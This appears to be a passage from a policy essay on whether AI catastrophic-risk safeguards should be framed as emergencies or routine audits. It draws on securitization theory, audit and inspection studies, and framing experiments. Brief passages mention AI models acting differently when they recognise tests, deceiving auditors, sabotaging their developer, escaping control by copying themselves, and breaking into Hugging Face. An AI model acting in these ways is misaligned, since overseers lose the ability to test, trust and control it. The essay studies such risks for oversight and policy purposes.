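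Alarm alone therefore cannot be relied on to produce drastic action. Officials who have accepted that a danger is serious will look for a way to respond, and the easiest one to find is a procedure they already have. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how administrators turn extraordinary concerns into matters of day-to-day management in this way.

Methmann and Rothe's argument is also awkward for supporters of the routine frame. If technical management draws its authority from talk of catastrophe, people who calmly advocate audits may be relying on others to warn of catastrophe. An agency that tests whether models can help people build biological weapons might struggle to keep its budget if nobody mentioned what such weapons could do.

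Their study interprets what people said about one issue, so it cannot show what climate policy would have looked like if everyone had spoken more calmly. *Emergency measures* offers a rival explanation. It compares terrorism with climate change and finds that governments justified and used exceptional measures against terrorism, but not against climate change. It attributes part of the difference to how immediate each danger was, whether a country could act alone, and what a response would cost. It gives most weight to the governments' ideology, which also affected how they judged the costs and the danger. On this account, an alarm can produce exceptional measures when a government is already inclined to take them.

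By these standards AI is a mixed case. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is a familiar kind of enemy, one that security agencies know how to deal with. A model that escapes control has no such enemy behind it, and its makers may be firms that the government wants to promote. Restricting a handful of frontier developers would inconvenience far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels, but a country that did so alone would worry about its rivals. If the comparison with terrorism holds, alarm about AI should lead to strong measures against misuse sooner than against loss of control.

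Rothe's later research suggests that apocalyptic beliefs can accompany very ambitious proposals as well as modest measures. According to *Apocalyptic thinking in global climate politics*, a summary by the German peace research institute IFSH, he found that some people who foresee a climate catastrophe want the United Nations to manage a planetary emergency. Others believe the catastrophe has already arrived and want to help vulnerable communities adapt. Governments have yet to adopt emergency management of the planet, however.

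### How American texts describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the languages of threat and risk in 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation", taking the initial codes from the theory and adding more after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

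Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly contrast Biden's 2023 executive order with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codes in the order and 3 percent in the report. For "militarization" the figures were 1.6 percent and 10.7 percent. They think the difference may reflect each body's purpose, since security bodies tend to look for adversaries. They also suggest the party in power may matter, but consider the evidence inconclusive. One of Donald Trump's own orders, from 2020, mostly treated AI as a matter of risk.

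These counts partly measure subject matter. The highest cited share of "militarization", 43.7 percent, comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. A report on that subject would be expected to discuss the military, and a calm account of military AI could score high without recommending anything exceptional. The order and the commission's report also come from different years, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and 25 hand-picked texts cannot represent American debate as a whole.

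Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who work for an organisation devoted to global catastrophic risks, conclude that governments should prefer risk management to the language of threat, and over time should handle AI through conventional policy. Their study of 25 texts gives this advice only limited support, because it examines language and has no data on which measures passed, whether companies complied or whether countries cooperated. The recommendation rests mainly on securitization theory's older warnings about emergency politics.

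They also accept that ordinary policy may have limits. Reporting rules fit within those limits, but they think a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Critics of the routine frame make a similar argument. The language of risk also has a drawback, since it can make insecurity seem like a permanent condition that people have to live with.

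### The nation and humanity

Anyone raising an alarm about AI has to say who is in danger, and governments may respond quite differently to a threat to the nation and a threat to humanity. Buzan and Wæver use the word "macrosecuritization" for cases where the thing under threat is larger than a state. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in a 2023 dissertation why states so often fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. The dissertation's abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

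Sears notes that no world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. One is that it endangers everyone, which gives rival powers a reason to agree on limits. The other is that an enemy will get it first, which gives each power a reason to hurry. Macrosecuritization fails when the second account prevails and leaders fear the rival more than the technology. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the strength and interests of the groups that promote each account at home, and on what leaders believe about the threat.

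Sears applied this to the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits the theory well, because the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree and then built enormous arsenals. Lewis-Jones (2025) adds in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that nuclear powers may also be unwilling to disarm because of "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is.

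Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which also made other countries safer. National self-interest can therefore protect humanity when the same danger threatens each state separately. A government that made AI developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, or guard their model weights against Chinese spies, would likewise protect people abroad.

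The interests of the nation and of humanity diverge when a government sees powerful AI as a prize. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how officials and companies used rivalry with China to argue against safeguards. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing an arms race to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed is a bad strategy even for a country that cares only about winning, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Such a country might therefore gain a lead of only a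 few months.

Telling politicians that AI is a matter of survival may persuade them to build it faster, so the emergency frame does not necessarily favour safeguards.

Appealing to humanity's interests does not remove the danger either. Hobson and Corry, writing about an earlier article by Sears, ask who would define those interests and choose the measures to protect them. They fear that existing powers would pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Countries that did not help write the AI rules would have good reason to share that fear, especially if the rules left the strongest models in American or Chinese hands.

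In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American name sounded routine, but the centre's duties included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers to national security and assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems.

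The changes give Sears's theory some support, since both governments described the work more as a matter of national security and less as a response to a danger shared by everyone. But they are weak evidence that protection declined, because testing whether models can help someone make biological weapons is useful under any of these names, and neither institute had the power to stop a company from releasing a model before or after the change.

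Governments can also use national-security powers to restrict AI companies severely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the researcher Jade Leung's 2019 prediction that national-security concerns would lead states to impose export controls on AI developers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. It acted without the agreement between great powers that Sears thought humanity's security required, and the order did not restrain developers in China.

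## When routine audits reduce harm and when they become ritual

Methmann complained that a climate scheme full of auditors and certificates protected business as usual. Sociologists have made similar complaints about compliance work for half a century. If the same is true of AI, a legislature could adopt every routine safeguard on offer and get orderly records without reducing the danger. But routine checks have also prevented injuries and cut pollution, and some of the evidence comes from randomised trials.

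### How compliance loses touch with the danger

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's classic *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations set up departments, procedures and plans largely because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation earns legitimacy, which brings money and staff, whether or not the procedures help with the work. When the procedures get in the way, people keep them on paper and carry on as before. This decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest, but only if outsiders don't look too closely. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organisations to avoid serious inspection or turn it into a ceremony.

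*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, explains why audits often fail to help. Auditing had spread through British public life, including to hospitals and universities, where auditors could rarely judge the treatment or the teaching. They instead checked the system of control, such as whether a procedure existed and whether someone had signed the form. Organisations then changed their work to leave a better trail for auditors. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly confirm that the risk committee met and kept minutes without learning whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

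The legal standard can also drift. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned workplace discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Companies created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. Courts gradually came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the companies helped decide what counted as obeying the law. Such symbolic compliance displays commitment to the law's aim but may do little to achieve it.

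California's SB 53 gives large AI developers a more direct role in setting the standards they must meet, because it requires them to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. A judge deciding what counts as reasonable care might start with what the leading companies already do, but can require more. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry.

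Some plans cannot work even if everyone follows them. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to do things that nobody knew how to do, such as rebuilding society after a nuclear war or cleaning up a huge oil spill. These plans reassure the public, and often the planners too, that someone is in control.

Clarke's best-known case is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The contingency plans made Alyeska, a company owned by several oil firms, mainly responsible for the immediate response. *Organizational Foresight*, a report based on ten days of fieldwork in Alaska that July, describes how people first notified Alyeska, as the plans required. But the equipment arrived late and could not handle so much oil. The spill spread over 3,000 square miles of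 sea and more than 350 miles of beaches. Clean-up crews rarely recover more than a small part of a large spill at sea, so better discipline could not have made the plan work as promised. A developer's plan for retrieving a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers might belong in the same category, because it would be hard to show in advance that anyone could carry it out.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how regular expert review can make a warning seem normal. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1981 engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable. Engineers and managers reviewed the evidence each time more damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return made it look more tolerable. In January 1986 engineers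 at the company that made the boosters argued against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, but managers overruled them. A seal failed and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" and stressed that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. The reviews were frequent, well documented and full of experts, but a run of safe flights could shift any limit they set. An AI company could make the same mistake by accepting a strange test result because it had proved harmless after the last three releases.

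These are studies of things that went wrong, so they show how compliance can fail but not how often. To learn how often it fails, researchers have to compare places that had the checks with similar places that did not.

### Checks that prevented injuries and pollution

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 firms the agency had inspected with 409 similar firms it had not. Injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

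They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because they did not trust the injury logs companies must keep by law. Levine (2012), in congressional testimony with the same title, explained that inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order companies to improve them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous on paper. In the late 1980s OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for bad record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. AI regulators could face the same problem, since a rise in reported incidents after audits begin may mean the audits are working.

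Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, which slightly overstates its rigor. The US Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers did not have the list from which the inspecting agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms themselves by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

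A federal OSHA programme provided a cleaner test, because between 2001 and 2010 it used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that inspections reduced injuries that kept people off work by about 4 percent over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 4 percent figure is probably an underestimate, because within three years inspectors also visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

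*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from Europe and North America and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a wide margin of error (3 to 43 percent). Few of the underlying studies were randomised, and the lottery produced much smaller effects, so part of the 25 percent probably reflects other differences between the workplaces. A safer guess for a single inspection is a modest effect of 4 to 9 percent, but an inspection in the federal programme cost the government only about $3,400.

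The inspectors in these studies worked for the government and could penalise the violations they found. Most proposals for AI rely on private auditors, and the best evidence on private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a standard report to the state regulator.

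Gujarat's audit scheme had reasonable formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, audit firms could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000.

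*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed the audit scheme for a random half of 473 factories. The new scheme assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

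Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust, but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new scheme reduced these by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

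Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was only slightly over.

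The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each change contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They followed the factories for only two years and acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The audit kept its yearly schedule and its standard form in both halves of the experiment. For one half of the factories it was largely a ritual, and for the other it was a working safeguard. Being routine therefore did not make the audit useless, and it did not make it effective either. (Nobody tried describing the pollution as an emergency, so the experiment offers no comparison between the two frames.)

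### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor

The successful checks had independent inspectors, a hazard they could measure, frequent feedback and real penalties. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, and independence is probably the easiest to improve.

Outside testing of frontier models was voluntary at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testers worked under confidential contracts and relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. One of the few exceptions was a review by METR, an independent evaluation group, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues consider it one of the first audits to reach even their lowest level of assurance. Auditors at that level still depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they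 could rule out serious deception only at the highest level.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. But Gujarat already had rules against conflicts of interest, and they achieved little while factories chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of having the audited company pay, along with other ways to fund audits, and want the alternatives explored urgently. The Gujarat results suggest that how auditors are paid should be near the centre of any audit law.

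Assigning auditors to companies will be harder for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so researchers could assign the firms to factories. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, few auditors understand their systems, and each audit would require months of learning about one company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. A central fund to pay auditors would be simpler to set up, and an oversight body could repeat some of their tests. Without such changes, AI auditors might depend on a few very large clients, which Brundage and colleagues identify as a cause of the failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard.

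The White House task force has ordered developers to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so this problem is immediate. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old scheme.

### What an AI auditor can measure

Gujarat's auditors could compare emissions with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. AI auditors have no comparable number for catastrophic risk, but they can measure some things that affect it. For example, they can hire hackers to try to steal the model weights, or count how often a safeguard blocks requests for help with a pathogen. These tests are easier to repeat than smoke measurements, because a company can store the exact version of the model it tested and let someone else test it again.

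Gujarat's factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so the college engineers arrived unannounced. An AI model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. AI auditors would therefore need tests that the model cannot tell from real work, and these are becoming harder to build.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more basic objection that AI companies engage in "safety revisionism", borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In older industries, a safety case has to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The standard for "safe enough" is set outside the safety case, ideally through public deliberation about how much risk people will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework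 uses the safety case to set that standard too. They make a similar point about red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies often use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

Their main worry is that armed forces will accept unreliable systems because the paperwork looks familiar. The same objection applies to presenting catastrophic AI safeguards as routine compliance, which appeals to people in large part because it resembles audits and inspections they already trust. If a company promises that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but doesn't define the term or give a probability, an auditor has very little to check.

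Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about what should replace these methods. They want companies to assess a system for a defined use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and someone who wants a weapon will not stick to the approved ones. They also treat deliberate misuse as largely outside safety engineering, and they regard the claim that models could cause harm on their own as speculative. Their dismissal of that claim looks weaker since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

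Traditional numerical standards would also be hard to meet. The strictest level in the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West use as an example allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To be 95 percent confident of meeting that level, a company would have to run about 30,000 tests without a failure. It could run that many on a filter for dangerous requests, but the result would hold only if the tests were a fair sample of real attacks, and attackers look for requests the testers missed.

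### Learning without a catastrophe

Workplace injuries happen every week, yet researchers with data on more than 13,000 workplaces struggled to distinguish the effect of inspections from chance. Nobody can run such a study on a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 percent a year, a decade without one would still be more likely than not (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so ten clean annual audits would be weak evidence that the auditors were looking at the right things. The Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, ran for about forty years before its disaster.

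Auditors can learn from smaller failures, and Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson from aviation that near misses often give early warning of a disaster. But near misses can also reassure people, as they did before the *Challenger* disaster, if people conclude from surviving them that the danger was small. One protection is to decide before a test which result will stop a release, and to give someone outside the company a say in whether that result has occurred. The if-then commitments in safety frameworks do part of this, but a company that can rewrite its framework can also change which result stops a release.

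Audit results also go out of date. A developer may change a model within days of an audit, whereas a factory's chimney changes little from month to month. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would make it harder for a company to rely on last year's certificate. It might also reduce what accountants call the expectations gap, in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that nothing is wrong.

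### Penalties that apply before the disaster

A fine imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, so penalties for AI developers have to apply to failures an auditor can find beforehand, such as a skipped test, a false report or badly protected model weights. The European Commission's fines and recall powers could work this way. But the Gujarat factories that were only slightly over the pollution limit did little to clean up, even when their auditors reported truthfully, because the regulator seldom punished such cases severely. AI companies might likewise fix only the problems for which they expect a serious penalty.

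For audits to reduce harm, somebody also has to read the reports. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator gave most audits only a cursory review because it assumed they were unreliable. Industry sued to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator was not following up on the reports. The suit failed, so factories had to keep buying audits that neither they nor the regulator believed.

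## Experiments on how AI risk is described

A legislature has to require audits before auditors can inspect anything, and supporters of the routine frame expect calm wording to make passing that requirement easier. Researchers have run several experiments on how people react to descriptions of AI risk, two of them with more than 10,000 participants. Most compare harms, such as extinction and job losses, and don't vary how the safeguard is worded.

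The experiments also measure different outcomes, which people tend to conflate when they argue about framing. Concern is how worried people are, or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Willingness to act means being ready to sign a petition or contact a representative. Support for a safeguard means wanting a particular measure, such as a test before release. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone without doing anything about it, or want an off-switch despite rarely thinking about AI.

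### What alarming stories do to concern

One complaint about the emergency frame is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

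The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Its published figures imply a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

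This weakens one reason for not discussing extinction in public. It doesn't resolve Kasirzadeh's worry that extinction will dominate policy, because a legislature has limited time even if voters can worry about two things at once.

Hoes and Gilardi also had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would see headlines that differed in subject but not in style. This suited their question, but a test of the routine-compliance frame would have to change the tone while keeping the subject the same.

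*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI risk raised concern, and stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories about statistics. An annual audit has no obvious victim, so presenting safeguards as routine compliance probably loses some of this effect.

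A headline also exposes readers to an alarming message only briefly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure, an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

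Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Answers changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

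The event had no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters who were given the same statement in a 2023 poll. The results therefore suggest that a long, direct argument can alarm people who are already willing to listen, but they are weak evidence about everyone else.

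### Which harms make people willing to act

Messages about extinction do badly when researchers ask people what would move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 what kind of message would push them to act on AI, such as by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each about children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

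Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

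Two of the study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But Seismic had already published research that pointed towards everyday concerns, and the study supports a campaign strategy that its authors recommend.

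The ranking also cannot show that talk of extinction puts people off. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. The study had no control group that read no message, and the researchers did not count signatures. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health.

People don't always correctly predict which messages will influence them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, researcher Ganga Shreedhar recalls that people said they preferred gentle climate messages, but urgent ones worked better in a test on 350,000 people.

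Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, even though such weapons could also cause a catastrophe. A legislator who wants developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons can therefore talk about the weapons without mentioning extinction. This message would still be alarming, so it wouldn't present the safeguard as routine compliance.

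Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, reported in March 2026 that extinction also did poorly in a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. Extinction scored 14 on an index of how strongly different harms mobilised people, while environmental harm scored 100. The trial was a more demanding test than a ranking of messages because one outcome was whether people signed a real petition. A funding proposal the lab posted on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, describes experiments of this type, which show people different AI harms and then measure their intentions and their actions.

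The index scores don't show how many more people signed after reading about the environment than after reading about extinction, which is the figure a campaigner would most want. The American study did not include the environment among its six themes, so which harm ranks first depends partly on which harms a study includes.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. The plan mixes the two approaches, since the public hears an urgent message about children or jobs while the legislature passes fairly ordinary regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan might get no further than age limits for chatbots. The audits might also miss catastrophic risks, because an auditor checking whether a chatbot harms teenagers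 has no reason to ask it about pathogens.

### Wanting action without taking it

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured what people wanted from politicians and whether they would act on it. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most participants read a statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. One version was optimistic, one was pessimistic, and a balanced one promised to promote the technology and protect workers. A control group read no statement.

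| Change compared with the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign a petition on the subject | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but had no clear effect on their willingness to sign. The balanced statement also made people more likely to want intervention, but it made them less willing to sign. Critics of the routine frame fear a similar result, in which a moderate message wins agreement but leaves fewer people willing to push for action.

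The experiment is only weak evidence for that fear, though. It was about jobs and the economy, and neither statement resembled a compliance rule. The balanced and pessimistic statements also made different claims and promises, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of tone.

Stated willingness was also a poor guide to behaviour. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so on Change.org. Battiston and colleagues could not link those signatures to the statement each person had read, so their results on mobilisation cover only stated willingness.

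The effects on policy preferences did not last either. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. A single statement may be too weak to change opinions for long, but a real regulator would describe its work the same way for years.

### Support for particular safeguards

Wanting politicians to act on AI is different from supporting a particular policy. In the same experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts, although the optimistic statement lowered the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene at all.

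Surveys often find large majorities for specific safeguards even when the wording isn't designed to increase support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful AI systems. Better wording could raise that figure by 14 points at most. If most voters already approve of a strong measure, reluctant voters may be a smaller obstacle than companies, legislators and the low priority that voters give the subject. Presenting safeguards as routine compliance might still help with companies and legislators, but polls of voters can't show whether it does.

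Poll respondents can also approve of an off-switch without giving anything up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made people face trade-offs through a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between policies whose features vary. In all seven countries it covered, people preferred safety to innovation. On average they also preferred government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for government authority might count against a scheme that leaves most of the checking to private auditors, however its supporters describe it. The experiment did not test different ways of describing the same policy.

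In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions as they heard messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), says that one sequence of messages in favour of safety guardrails worked with all of them. The sequence started with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

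Focus groups are too small to measure how much such a message changes national opinion, but the result suggests that extinction may have scored poorly partly because it was presented alone, before people were given any reason to believe in it. The large experiments on AI messages had finished before the break-in became public. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people struggle with a danger that has no precedent, and campaigners can now cite the break-in as a small precedent.

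### What gets a legislator's attention

Research on the people who write bills, as opposed to voters, is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys about AI have covered political elites less often than the public or AI experts. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators as part of a study of how AI policy becomes partisan, but the survey was not an experiment on wording.

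In the closest experiment, run in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They randomly varied the message. Some legislators received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff also varied whether the message emphasised economic competition or ethics.

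They then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28 percent compared with the control group and stories increased it by 34 percent. They concluded that stories were as effective as expert information. Legislators engaged equally with the economic and ethical messages.

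This is mildly encouraging for the routine frame, because dry material did about as well as a story about a wrongful arrest. But a fact sheet about AI is not a compliance rule, and none of the stories had to convince anyone that humanity was in danger. The experiment also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when many legislators had little reason to form an opinion about AI. Clicking on a link shows curiosity but not necessarily support, since a legislator might click to prepare an argument against regulation.

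### An experiment on the two frames

A search for experiments published up to early December 2026 found none that compared emergency wording with compliance wording for the same AI safeguard, and none that described the same AI policy as "safety" to some people and as "security", "audits" or "standards" to others. Any claim that renaming the British and American AI institutes made their work more acceptable is therefore a guess.

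A direct test could show some participants a rule on testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons, worded as an emergency measure, and show others the same rule worded as a routine audit item. The duty, deadline and penalty should be identical, and half of the copies of each version should mention an auditor. Otherwise, participants might prefer the compliance version because somebody checks the work, and the researchers would wrongly attribute that preference to its tone.

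Participants would say how worried they were and whether they would vote for the requirement, given its approximate cost. The researchers would then offer them a real petition and record which wording each signer had read.

Several weeks later, the same people would learn that a model had failed its biological test, and would say whether the government should take it off the market or halt the development of more capable models. This second stage would test whether routine wording weakens support for stronger measures later. If people who had read the audit version were less willing to support a halt, critics of the routine frame would have the evidence they currently lack. If they were equally or more willing, the critics' fear would look exaggerated, at least for the public. The researchers could also ask participants what a passed audit proves, to find out whether the audit version gives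 people too much confidence in the model.

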